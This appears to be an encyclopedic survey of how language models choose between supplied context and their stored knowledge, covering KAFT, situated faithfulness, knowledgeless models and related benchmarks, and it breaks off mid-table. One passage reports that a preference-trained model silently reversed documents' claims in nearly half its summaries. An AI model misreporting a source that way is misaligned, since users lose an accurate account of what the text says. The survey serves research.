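# Controllable context reliance in language models: choosing between supplied text and the model's own knowledge

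## Two sources of knowledge and what it means to choose between them

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a large amount of it. It can draw on two sources to answer a factual question. One is its parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can answer from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without any supplied text. The other is the context, which is text supplied with the question, such as an uploaded contract or a web page. "Knowledge" is a loose word here. Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) concede in *DisentQA* that it may be anthropomorphic, but they use it because it is useful, as does most of the field. Context reliance is how far the model's answer follows the context when the two sources disagree. Since 2022, several research groups have tried to make it controllable.

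People supply context because the knowledge stored in a model's weights goes out of date. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of men's football. Argentina were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, and a model whose training data ends before that match will go on naming Argentina. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) notes that retraining a model to correct what it has stored is costly, so it is cheaper to add the newer fact to the model's input. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component called the retriever finds relevant passages in a collection of documents. The model then receives those passages with the question and writes an answer. A reader cannot tell whether a correct answer came from the passages or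 from the weights, and *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) described the division of labour between the two sources in such systems as "ambiguous and opaque".

### One question, two right answers

Suppose the context is the single sentence "The capital of France is London" and the question is "What is the capital of France?" Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, use this pair to explain the problem. The model's closed-book answer, the one it gives when it sees the question alone, is Paris. The answer in the context is London. This is a knowledge conflict: the context and the model's own knowledge give different answers to the same question. (Two retrieved passages can also contradict each other, and a model can answer differently when someone rewords a question. Those are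 separate problems.)

The right answer is Paris if the person wants to know what is true and London if they want to know what the document says, and the bare question does not settle which they meant. A model that replies "Paris" to someone asking about the document has misreported it. People can have ordinary reasons to want the document's answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, mention compliance work, creative writing and hypothetical scenarios as uses where a person may want the model to keep to a text even if the text is false.

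The appropriate context reliance can change a lot within one conversation, even when the text and the user stay the same. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a user gives the model a newspaper opinion article and asks for its main argument. The answer has to come from the article. The user then asks for criticisms of the argument. A useful reply now needs outside knowledge of the issue, because the article's writer may have presented misleading claims as settled fact.

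*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested this observation by holding the underlying facts constant and varying the task, from copying a sentence out of a passage to answering from memory with the passage present only as a distraction. Contradictions between the passage and the model's own knowledge hardly affected copying but lowered performance on the other tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, told to answer only from the passage, scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible false claim than when it agreed with the model. Told to answer only from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge and 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. Adding an explanation of the contradiction to the passage raised accuracy on the task that required the context and lowered it on the task that required memory, so greater context reliance can help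 or hurt depending on the task.

Grading is a less obvious case of following supplied text. Developers often use one model to mark another's answers against a reference answer. Sun and colleagues found an item that asked whether a toothache can be treated at home. The reference answer was yes, and the answer under review also said yes but recommended sandpaper and motor oil, as its source passage had. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. That verdict is understandable, but the instructions asked for a comparison with the reference answer.

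### Four kinds of context

The choice between London and Paris arises only when the context conflicts with what the model has stored. The context may also agree with the stored knowledge, be irrelevant to the question, or be absent. The table shows the answers that three simple rules give in each case for a model whose closed-book answer is Paris.

| Kind of context | Example | Context-first rule | Memory-first rule | Context-only rule |
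|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Conflicting | "The capital of France is London." | London | Paris | London |
| Irrelevant | "France has a long Atlantic coast." | Paris | Paris | "I don't know" |
| Absent | No text | Paris | Paris | "I don't know" |

The rules come from Wu and colleagues. Under a context-first rule, the model uses the context if it contains an answer and otherwise falls back on its own knowledge. Under a memory-first rule, the model uses its own knowledge unless it is uncertain, in which case it uses the context. These two rules differ in one row of the table. They agree whenever the model has nothing stored. For a question about last Tuesday's board meeting, for example, the model takes the answer from the minutes under either rule.

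Both rules require the model to make a judgment. A memory-first model has to gauge its own certainty, and would answer London if it were unsure about France. A context-first model has to decide whether the text is relevant. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) counts a context as relevant only if it logically entails an answer, not if it merely shares a topic with the question. In one of its examples, the question is how British art has survived in Normandy, but the passage describes how Norman art has survived in Britain. A version of T5, a Google language model, replied with the stonework and metalwork from the passage, even though the passage did not answer the question.

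### How researchers make a conflict

When the context agrees with the model's own knowledge, we can't tell which source the model used, because both give the answer Paris. Researchers therefore create disagreement, and the standard technique is entity substitution, introduced by Longpre and colleagues. It starts from a question *q*, its answer *a* and a passage *c* that contains the answer. Software selects the questions whose answer is a person, a date, a number, an organisation or a place. It chooses a substitute *a′*, replaces every occurrence of *a* in the passage, and records *a′* as the answer that the new passage *c′* supports, leaving the question unchanged. For example, if the question asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, a passage saying that the country declared war on Germany is changed to say that it declared war on Taiwan. The altered passage is a counterfactual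 context, meaning one that supports a false answer.

The choice of substitute affects how fluent the altered passage is. In the main version, the substitute comes from the answers to other questions in the same dataset and has the same type as the original answer, so Mary Quant replaces Saint Peter in a passage about the gates of heaven. A deliberately absurd version uses a substitute of a different type, replacing Saint Peter with the United Nations. The researchers graded samples by hand and found 98% of the original passages fluent, compared with 84% of the same-type swaps and 16% of the absurd ones.

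They scored models with a memorization ratio,

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of altered passages on which the model still gives the original answer and *p*ₛ the share on which it gives the substitute. If a model kept the original answer 30 times in 100, took the substitute 50 times and said something else 20 times, the ratio would be 30/80, or 0.375. Those 20 other answers vanish from the score, which is a weakness, because in these experiments altered passages often pushed models into answers that matched neither source. On questions similar to the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters (individual weights).

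Models' apparent stubbornness toward passages with a swapped-in false answer was probably due in part to clumsy editing. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that the rest of a swapped passage can still contain clues to the original answer. One such passage stated that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. They therefore had ChatGPT write a whole passage supporting each false answer. One describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace and a listing on the government's website. Models that had resisted the swapped passages mostly accepted the written ones. On a set of questions about named entities, GPT-4's memorization ratio, which measures how often a model keeps its remembered answer, was 8.9% when it saw two written passages for the false answer and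 none against it. The ratio was 65.4% when it saw one passage for each answer.

Fouilhé and colleagues found the same pull in 31 models, starting from one-line conflicts almost identical to the France example. Expanding the false sentence into a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) made the context's answer more probable in every model. The wording of the question sometimes mattered even more. Changes such as replacing the question with a sentence that opened with "Of course" could move Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory by as much as 95 percentage points. The London sentence is good for explaining a knowledge conflict, but a single line like it is nearly worthless for measuring how a model behaves in general.

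### Checking what the model knew beforehand

If the context says the capital of France is London and a model answers "London", it has chosen the context over its own knowledge only if it would otherwise have answered "Paris". Fouilhé and colleagues found that some small models almost never gave a book's true author when the context named a false one. Those models also named the right author 0% of the time when asked without context, so their apparent faithfulness to the context was not a choice between two sources. When asked for capitals without context, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters were right at least 85% of the time, so the two sources do compete on that task.

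Researchers now screen for this, with varying strictness. Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly when given the original passage, which is a weak check because the model could have copied the answer from the passage. Li and colleagues used questions that all five of their models could answer without a passage. Sun and colleagues asked for the same fact in several phrasings and kept it only if the model answered consistently and rejected the alternative. They did this because a model asked a single yes-or-no question tends to agree with whatever the question suggests. Xie and colleagues had each model write out the background to its answer, then showed it that background as evidence. Vicuna-33B changed its answer on 16.6% of the questions about named entities, and the researchers discarded those questions because the model's beliefs were too weak to test.

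Xie and colleagues also kept items where the model's firm answer was false. Such items are not rare, since GPT-4 was wrong on 48.7% of the same set when it answered without supplied text. One model named the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the conflicting passage named the right one. Most other tests keep only facts that the model has right and then contradict them, so the context is wrong in every item. This simplifies scoring, but it is the reverse of the football example, where the supplied text is right and the weights are out of date. A high score for resisting the context on such a test is weak evidence that resistance would be wise in a product that retrieves current news.

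### The people involved, and four answers to "who decides?"

Four parties have some claim on the choice. The developer trains the model, and the operator builds a product on it, such as a search tool sold to lawyers. The user is the person who uses the product, in this case a lawyer. The author of the text is whoever wrote the context. That person may never have heard of the product, or may have planted false text for a model to find. One person can fill two roles, as when a user uploads notes she wrote.

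A model follows some rule for choosing between the two sources even if nobody picks one. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five recent models false documents about facts that every model had recalled correctly at least 80% of the time. On most of the question sets, the models usually adopted the document's answer, and only about a third of all responses flagged the conflict. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models relied on their own knowledge more often than the other three, so a user who switches products may get a different rule without knowing it.

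The alternatives to leaving this to chance are a fixed default, which is one rule trained into the model and applied in every use, and a source setting, which is an instruction, a product option or a number that selects the source each time. Behind the designs lie four views of whose choice it should be:

- The author of the text decides under a fixed order such as that of Li and colleagues, who trained models to rank relevant context above their own knowledge, so that the answer is London.
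- The model decides if it weighs the two sources case by case, and it would presumably reject a claim as odd as this one.
- The reader decides if the model gives both answers and labels the source of each, as Aharoni and colleagues trained theirs to do.
- The writer of an instruction decides in the task that Minder and colleagues designed, where "Ignore the context" calls for Paris and "Only listen to the context" for London, and that writer could be the developer, the operator or the user.

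## The case for a fixed order: relevant text first

Li and colleagues wanted a model to rank its sources in one order, whatever the question:

relevant context > the model's own knowledge > irrelevant context.

This is the context-first rule as a fixed default, which the developer trains into the weights.

The main advantage of a fixed order is that it makes facts easier to update. Suppose a shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, and a model has learned the old figure. Li and colleagues point out that retraining is expensive and that even preparing the corrected training text is hard, because the old fact may appear in many wordings or follow from several sentences taken together. Other researchers have developed ways to edit a single fact in a model's weights, but these can disturb unrelated facts. With a fixed order, the shop changes one line in its refund policy and the model's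 answers change with it. Two shops with different policies can also use the same model.

This order also requires only a fairly modest judgment from the model. A careful reader can tell whether a passage answers a question from the two alone. Judging whether the passage is true requires outside knowledge, and the model's may be out of date.

### How knowledge-aware fine-tuning works

Li and colleagues found that existing models did not keep to this order, so they trained it in with a method they named knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT). Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of the wanted behaviour. Let *M* be the model before fine-tuning and *M′* the model afterwards. Let *q* be the question, *c* the context and *a* the answer that the context supports. The label *r* is 1 if the context is relevant and 0 if it is not. The training aims to satisfy two equations,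 in which the plus sign joins two pieces of text:

*r* = 1: *M′*(*c* + *q*) = *a*

*r* = 0: *M′*(*c* + *q*) = *M*(*q*)

If the context is "The capital of France is London", then *r* is 1 and the target answer is London. If the context is a sentence about the French coast, then *r* is 0 and the target is the original model's answer to the question alone. The model never receives *r*, so it has to learn to infer relevance from the context and the question.

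The training set contains four types of example. The table applies them to the France question, for a model whose closed-book answer is Paris.

| Type of context | Example | Target output |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris (from context) |
| Counterfactual | "The capital of France is London." | London (from context) |
| Irrelevant | "France has a long Atlantic coast." | Paris (irrelevant context) |
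| Empty | No text | Paris (empty context) |

The words in brackets are part of the target, so the fine-tuned model prints a judgment of the context beside each answer. After KAFT, T5 answered the question about British art in Normandy with "In museums (irrelevant context)". The answer is poor, but a reader can see that it isn't presented as coming from the passage. The judgment is also a prediction and can be wrong.

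In TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions whose passages come from a search system, a passage can contain the answer without entailing it. For example, a passage about a novelist's travels might mention Paris without indicating that it is the capital of France. Li and colleagues required relevant passages to entail an answer, so they kept only those that contained the answer, shared enough words with the question and passed a check by a separate model trained to recognise entailment. Their irrelevant contexts included easy cases, which were passages picked at random, and hard ones, which discussed the right topic or even the right people without answering the question.

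To make the counterfactual examples, they first gave T5 a prompt that proposed a game of writing fake answers, with nine worked examples. When asked in which country Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance, T5 gave "Russia" instead of the real answer, "Hungary". They then threw out fake answers that were too long or too similar to the real one. Finally, software replaced every "Hungary" in the passage with "Russia". Based on the published sampling weights, only about one in twenty training examples was counterfactual.

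The least obvious part of the design is the label for irrelevant contexts, which is the model's own closed-book answer. Most question-answering datasets pair every passage with the true answer, even if the passage doesn't help. Li and colleagues call training on such data noisy fine-tuning. When the model doesn't know the answer and the passage is useless, this training requires the model to produce an answer it has no way to find. After many such examples, it starts to ignore passages, even useful ones. Training on the closed-book answer avoids this problem because the model could already produce that answer without the passage.

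To collect these labels, Li and colleagues asked each original model the questions without a passage. Their prompts included examples of admitting ignorance, and they recorded "unsure" whenever a model declined to answer. One drawback of KAFT is that it trains a model to repeat its old mistakes when the text doesn't help. Another is that every model needs its own training set.

### Results on T5 and PaLM

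The 2022 tests covered two versions of T5 and the 8, 62 and 540 billion parameter versions of PaLM, another Google language model. Li and colleagues measured two properties. Controllability is how often a model gives the false answer stated in a counterfactual passage, and an output passes if it contains more than 80% of that answer's words. Robustness is how often a model avoids copying from a passage that human annotators had marked as not answering the question, and an output passes if fewer than half of its words appear in the passage. The robustness test is lenient, since an invented answer passes as long as the model didn't copy it from the passage.

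Both before and after ordinary fine-tuning, larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions but were more likely to ignore a passage that contradicted their own knowledge. With KAFT, PaLM 540B scored 24 times as high on controllability and 6 times as high on robustness as it did after noisy fine-tuning, while its accuracy with normal passages stayed about the same. These multiples are so large partly because the noisily fine-tuned model did so poorly. No score can exceed 100%, so that model must have followed the counterfactual passages at most about 4% of the time. Compared with the original PaLM 540B, the KAFT model scored 1.6 times as high on robustness.

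Much of the improvement in controllability came without training on false passages. The table shows controllability on altered trivia passages for models that saw no counterfactual examples in training. The models in each row were trained on cleaner data than those in the row above.

| Training data, without counterfactuals | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT, with trivia passages that merely contain the answer | 20% | 51% |
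| KAFT, with the stricter relevance filters | 33% | 54% |
| KAFT, with all trivia data removed | 52% | 69% |

The models in the last row did best on a trivia test even though they had no training on trivia questions. This is good evidence for the explanation above that models learn to ignore text when noisy fine-tuning includes examples in which the text was useless. The result is also useful to anyone who trains a model on retrieved passages.

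Counterfactual training could make the model absorb the false answers as its own knowledge. Li and colleagues checked for this by asking the training questions again without any passage. PaLM 540B gave the planted false answer 0.6% of the time before KAFT and 0.7% afterwards. The largest change was in the smaller T5, from 6.1% to 7.2%.

The evidence is limited because the test passages came from the same word-swapping procedure as the training passages, although with different entities in the prompts. KAFT clearly taught these models to follow edited passages that they had resisted. It is less clear how much it would add for well-written documents, since Xie and colleagues later found that models accept fluent false passages far more readily than swapped ones. The lower half of the order is also in some doubt. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports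 that, in a simplified setting, fine-tuning taught a model to use supplied facts but not to use them selectively, so it did badly when the supplied fact was irrelevant.

### Who controls a "controllable" model

Li and colleagues took the word "controllability" from control theory, where it means that outside inputs can bring a system into any of its possible states. Here the input is the passage, so whoever supplies the text controls the answer. That may be an operator who edits a handbook, a user who uploads a file, or a stranger whose web page the retriever finds.

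None of KAFT's four types of training example includes an instruction about which source to use, so a user who types "ignore the document" can't rely on the model to obey. She can get the model's own answer by removing the document, but many products fetch documents without showing them to her. The operator can change what the model reads, but not the priority it gives relevant text over its own knowledge.

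Li and colleagues proposed two extensions that would loosen this, and left both for future work. One is a longer ranking:

relevant context 1 > relevant context 2 > the model's own knowledge > relevant context 3 > all irrelevant contexts.

A law firm, for example, could rank statutes first, then its own memos, then what the model already knows, and the open web last. This longer ranking would also settle disagreements between documents, which the original order doesn't address. The model would need some way to identify each passage's source.

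The other proposal started as a way to avoid building a separate dataset for every model. During training, the model would answer each question paired with an irrelevant passage twice, once with the passage and once without it, and would learn to bring the first answer closer to the second. This needs extra computation, and Li and colleagues did not know whether it would make models more robust. But they noticed that it resembles classifier-free guidance, an image-generation technique that combines predictions made with and without the prompt and lets people adjust the prompt's strength after training. A similar adjustment for context would turn the fixed order into a setting, and whoever chose the setting would share control with the supplier of the text.

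### Training for context faithfulness since 2024

Later work mostly still ranks the supplied text first but changes the training method. *Context-DPO* (2024) uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and treats the answer that follows the context as the better one. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training favours those that score well. Training on 10,000 synthetic questions, some about counterfactual passages, raised the average score of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, from 47.7% to 70.3% across 11 tasks, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4o. The trained model also kept its closed-book accuracy. *SI-FACT* (Fu, 2025) has the same Llama model write faithful and unfaithful answers, then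 trains it to tell them apart. This raised the rate at which it followed misleading passages from 57.3% to 76.0%, while the best of three plain prompts telling it to use the context reached 69.2%. *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) rewards an answer according to how much less probable it becomes when the most important supporting document is removed. This raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 84.5% to 89.5% on a test that uses placeholders to prevent reliance on stored knowledge. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) continues the older method of swapping names, with 99,094 published training examples.

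*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern in summarising similar to the 2022 finding that larger models ignore context more. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents, identical except for one central claim, which models accepted in one version and rejected in the other. They then compared how often summaries from 22 models and training checkpoints reported each version's claim as written. For Llama-3.1, the gap between the two versions was 7.2 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 points at 70 billion. Preference training with DPO widened the gap from 4.2 to 31.2 points in the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu-3, another open model. On health misinformation and other sensitive topics, this model reversed the document's claim without saying so in 46.9% of its summaries.

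Some of this reflects refusals to summarise a harmful claim, which a developer may want, rather than reliance on the model's own knowledge. But *Context-DPO* uses DPO to make models more faithful to text, so the effect of DPO seems to depend on which answers the developer marks as better. Further training can also weaken a fixed order. *ChipLingo* (2026) describes a model that began to make less use of retrieved documents after extra training on chip design. It could do worse when given the correct document than when given none. The remedy was a set of training examples much like those in KAFT, with correct, irrelevant and incomplete retrieval results.

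### Keeping facts out of the weights

KAFT keeps a model's knowledge but ranks it second to relevant text. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tried to stop the model from acquiring most of that knowledge. Before pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, they used software to find names of people, places, organisations, products and the like, then replaced each with a placeholder such as PERSON184. A name keeps its placeholder within a document but not across documents, so the model can follow a story about PERSON184 without learning lasting facts about a real person. They left dates and quantities unchanged. The software missed roughly 13% of names.

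When someone uses the model, the same software masks the names in the question and the context. The model answers in placeholders, and the software puts the real names back. For example, "The capital of France is London" becomes a sentence about two numbered places. Nothing in the masked text suggests Paris, so the final answer should be London.

For each knowledgeless model, Cohen and colleagues trained a standard model with the same design on the same amount of text, then fine-tuned both for each test. The table shows one such pair, with 1.7 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of pretraining text. The retrieval rows use passages from a keyword search of Wikipedia.

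| Test | Standard model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory (LAMA) | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| Questions from memory (SQuAD) | 24.7% | 1.1% |
| Search questions with retrieval (Natural Questions) | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| Trivia questions with retrieval (TriviaQA) | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| Checking claims with retrieval (FEVER) | 79.6 | 84.2 |

Recall from memory almost vanished, but scores with retrieved text rose by about 26% on the search questions, 20% on trivia and 6% on claim checking, relative to the standard model. Damaging the training text in other ways didn't have the same effect. When Cohen and colleagues swapped names at random instead of masking them, the score on the search questions reached only 38.1.

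A knowledgeless model has little in the middle rank of the fixed order, which is the model's own knowledge. A KAFT model that receives a useless passage can still answer "Paris" from memory. A knowledgeless model has to look for better text or decline to answer, and these models did both more often than standard models. Given a search tool, the knowledgeless model used it on 56% of the search questions, compared with 41% for the standard model, and it gave unsupported answers 13.2% of the time, compared with 21.5%. Cohen and colleagues accept that a standard model may do better when retrieval fails completely or when people mainly want well-established facts.

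The experiments are small by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, and it is unclear whether the gains would hold at the scale of a commercial model. Converting an existing model doesn't work as well. When Cohen and colleagues continued training a standard model on masked text, its average closed-book accuracy fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, compared with 2.9% for a model trained on masked text from the start. A developer who wants a knowledgeless model would therefore have to pay for a new pretraining run.

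### When the document is wrong

The obvious objection to putting relevant text first is that a model will then follow a false document over its own correct knowledge. Requiring relevance doesn't prevent this, because a false passage that plainly answers the question is as relevant as a true one. KAFT trains models on such passages. Tan and colleagues call the resulting answers "faithfully wrong", and they concede that their reward may penalise a model for a correct answer that contradicts an erroneous document. They reduce the problem by also scoring answers for correctness, but they can do this only in training, where the right answers are known.

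Defenders of the fixed order can reply that the operator is responsible for document quality. Cohen and colleagues describe their aim as reliance on "validated context", which assumes that somebody has checked the text before the model reads it. Documents are easier for people to check than weights, because an editor can see who wrote a document and when, and can correct it once for every user. A model that can override its documents may also override these corrections. If it was trained before the 2026 World Cup final, a true report that Spain are the champions contradicts its stored knowledge just as a false report would.

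The reply is convincing for a hospital's drug protocols or a company's staff handbook, where someone is responsible for what the documents say. It is much weaker for a product that searches the open web, because anyone can publish a page and the operator hasn't read the pages. Training a model to rely on evidence does not remove the problem. When Cohen and colleagues added irrelevant or misleading sentences to good evidence, the knowledgeless model's score fell from 92.0 to 82.6 and the standard model's from 91.2 to 78.5. A document that is false throughout would presumably be harder still, because it contains no good evidence for the model to find.

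Li and colleagues proposed a longer ranking that would let an operator place the web below the model's own knowledge. But the model would then reject true news from the web whenever it conflicted with an older fact in its weights. Other researchers train the model itself to decide when a document is wrong, as in *Parameters vs. Context* (2026).

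## The case for letting the model judge which source is right

In May 2024, a search engine's AI-written answers recommended adding glue to pizza sauce and eating one rock a day. Both answers were faithful to the retrieved pages, which were a forum joke and a satirical article. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, use these errors to argue against always favoring retrieved text. They don't think relying on the model's memory is any safer. On their own test questions, a Qwen3.5 model given no context was right 43.4% of the time and wrong 44.6% of the time.

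Advocates of letting the model judge argue that if neither source is always better, any fixed order of preference will give some wrong answers. Users often can't say which source is right, since they would have little reason to ask if they already knew, and neither can the operator of a web search product. The model can at least compare the passage with what it learned in training. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) separates "compliance", in which the retrieved text overrides what the model has stored, from "resolution", the approach these advocates want, in which the system has to detect the disagreement and settle it.

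### Situated faithfulness

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, named the goal situated faithfulness. A model has it to the extent that it answers correctly whether the context is right or wrong. It should keep its own answer when that answer is correct, and defer to the text when it is unsure or the evidence is convincing. Let *R* be the model's accuracy when the context is right and *W* its accuracy when the context is wrong. The score is the average of the two:

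*S* = (*R* + *W*) / 2.

A model that copied every context perfectly would score 50%. A wrong context can't help a model with a question it couldn't answer anyway, so *W* can't exceed closed-book accuracy, which limits the overall score. GPT-4o's closed-book accuracy averaged 70.8% across the study's six question sets, so the highest score it could get was 85.4%.

The researchers asked each question twice, once with a correct context and once with a wrong one. Most of the wrong contexts were correct passages that a language model had rewritten to support a false answer. To see how models handle ordinary human mistakes, the researchers also built RedditQA from Reddit posts with factual errors. Software found posts that made factual claims, and GPT-4o flagged the doubtful ones and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. People checked the answers against authoritative sources.

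When the researchers placed the context before the question, GPT-4o scored 53.9%, barely better than it would have scored by always copying the answer from the context, and well below the 70.8% it reached without context. On RedditQA, it answered 84.1% of the questions correctly by itself and 12.5% after reading the mistaken post. Some of this drop came from the model following the prompt, which told it to use the context, rather than from failing to recognize that the context was wrong.

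Huang and colleagues recovered much of the loss with a different prompt, which had the model write its own answer and the context's answer separately, then reason about its confidence in each before choosing. The best prompting method of this kind raised GPT-4o's score by 24.2 points, to about 78%. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, did better with a rule than with prompting. The rule kept the model's own answer whenever the probability it gave that answer passed a threshold. Rules based on confidence in the model's own answer also worked better than rules based on confidence in the context, which suggests that these models judge their own knowledge more reliably than the text they are given.

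The researchers then trained Llama to do the reasoning. When its closed-book answer was wrong, they gave it a correct passage and asked it to explain why the passage was right. They also falsely told it that its own answer was right and asked it to defend that answer. They used the first explanation as the preferred example and the second as the rejected one. When the closed-book answer was correct, they reversed the roles. Preference training on these pairs raised the average score from 53.5% to 62.4%.

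One test question asked where Richard Daley had been mayor for 21 years, and the passage said Philadelphia. Before training, Llama correctly listed the Daley family's years in Chicago, then answered Philadelphia because the passage was detailed and it had no information about Daley in other cities. After training, it rejected the passage and answered Chicago.

The training helped much less where the model knew little. On trivia questions with wrong contexts, accuracy rose from 34.0% to 61.0%. On ClashEval, a question set where Llama got only 19.3% of answers right without context, accuracy rose from 11.3% to 13.3%. Llama also learned slightly more from its own explanations than from GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues say this is because GPT-4o's explanations can rely on facts Llama never learned, which teaches Llama to make things up.

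### Correct and incorrect claims from users and documents

Context can also come from the user, who may be mistaken. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. One question asks where a revolving door is used as a security measure, and the right answer is a bank. The researchers put short claims before the question, such as "The answer is bank, I assume" for a user or "The answer is bank, documents say" for a document. The wrong claims named a department store.

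Each question appeared in 13 versions. One had no claim, four had a single claim (correct or wrong, from a user or a document), and eight had one claim from the user and one from the document, in both orders. For the wrong claims, the researchers used the model's own wrong answer if it had given one, and otherwise the wrong option it rated most likely. This makes the test fairly hard, because these are the wrong answers the model is most likely to accept.

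They measured two rates on the versions with a single claim:

- Resistance is how often a model keeps its correct answer when the claim is wrong.
- Acceptance is how often a model whose own answer is wrong adopts a correct claim.

They called a model "selective" if its acceptance and resistance rates were both at least 0.5, and "impressionable" if only acceptance reached 0.5. Between 18 and 26 of the 27 models (66.7% to 96.3%) were impressionable, depending on the question set and on whether the claim came from a user or a document. Average acceptance was between 0.78 and 0.90, and average resistance was between 0.31 and 0.41. Most models also gave more weight to documents than to users, although the claims had the same content and the documents offered no evidence.

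In the Llama and Qwen3 families, training after pretraining raised resistance on mathematics from 0.16 to 0.42, but on common sense only from 0.34 to 0.35. A model can check a sum by working it out again from the question, but it has no comparable way to check a common-sense fact such as where revolving doors are found.

### What fine-tuning gained and lost

Li, Chu and colleagues then fine-tuned two models of about 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples. "Plain" training used questions without any claims, while "mixed" training used 30% plain questions and 70% questions with claims of every kind. The target was always the true answer. The first four number columns below give accuracy, and "opposed claims" means that the user and the document disagreed.

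| Model and training | No claim | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Opposed claims | Resistance | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 66.1% | 96.7% | 10.7% | 59.9% | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain | 76.1% | 96.7% | 21.4% | 66.5% | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B, mixed | 74.6% | 89.6% | 51.7% | 73.7% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Llama3-8B, original | 54.1% | 93.6% | 16.1% | 59.6% | 0.25 | 0.86 |
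| Llama3-8B, plain | 64.0% | 90.4% | 27.3% | 65.0% | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Llama3-8B, mixed | 63.5% | 85.8% | 44.3% | 67.2% | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Mixed training made both models selective by the researchers' definition. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy under wrong claims by 41 points, and plain training achieved about a quarter of that gain. (An instruction to use only its own knowledge also raised Qwen3-8B's resistance.) But mixed training lowered the model's accuracy under correct claims by 7 points, and the model failed to adopt about a third of the corrections it needed.

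The design of the test largely explains this trade-off. "The answer is bank, documents say" and "The answer is department store, documents say" differ only in the answer, so nothing in the wording shows which is true. The model can only compare the claim with its own knowledge. If it learns to rely more on that knowledge, it will keep more of its correct answers but also more of its mistakes.

Still, training did more than make the models reject more claims. If a model accepted claims at a fixed rate, regardless of whether they were true, its resistance and acceptance would add up to at most 1. For Qwen3-8B the sum rose from 1.10 to 1.32, so it got better at telling correct claims from wrong ones, though it remained far from the maximum of 2.

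Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often outside claims are right. Based on the accuracies in the table, the original Qwen3-8B would beat the mixed version if more than about 85% of the claims it was given were correct. It would beat the version with plain training above about 81%. A well-kept company handbook is probably that accurate, but an internet forum may not be. These figures come from one-line claims and multiple-choice questions, so the thresholds for real documents would be different.

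### Reinforcement learning on mixed conflicts

Real documents can also contradict each other, so a model may have to judge between documents as well as between a document and its own memory. In *ReCon*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models on both kinds of conflict at once. They first asked each question without documents. To create a conflict with memory, they then showed the model one to three false documents if it had answered correctly, or one correct document if it had answered wrongly. For conflicts between documents, they combined one correct document with one to three false ones. The data therefore include cases where the model should rely on the text and cases where it should rely on its memory.

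The prompt includes a warning that the documents may be unreliable or entirely wrong. It also includes an instruction to answer from a reliable document if there is one, and otherwise from the model's own knowledge if the model is highly confident. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, and training reinforces answers that earn more than the average reward across the model's attempts at that question.

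In this scheme, the model learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails, because no attempt beats the average. Ma and colleagues also found that the kind of conflict with the stronger training signal came to dominate, and that training on one kind and then the other made the model worse at the first. ReCon tracks the strength of each signal. When the signal from one kind falls behind, ReCon returns to questions of that kind on which every attempt failed, picks a promising attempt, and has the model try again from a point where its uncertainty rose sharply.

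The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on ConflictBANK, a set of questions with true and false documents. The score measures word overlap with the correct answer. GRPO is the standard form of this reinforcement learning. KCR is designed for conflicts between documents, and Knowledgeable-R1 for conflicts with the model's memory. Ma and colleagues retrained all of them on the same data.

| Method | Between documents | Documents against memory | Overall |
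|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 78.4 | 74.2 | 76.6 |
| KCR | 82.2 | 74.6 | 79.3 |
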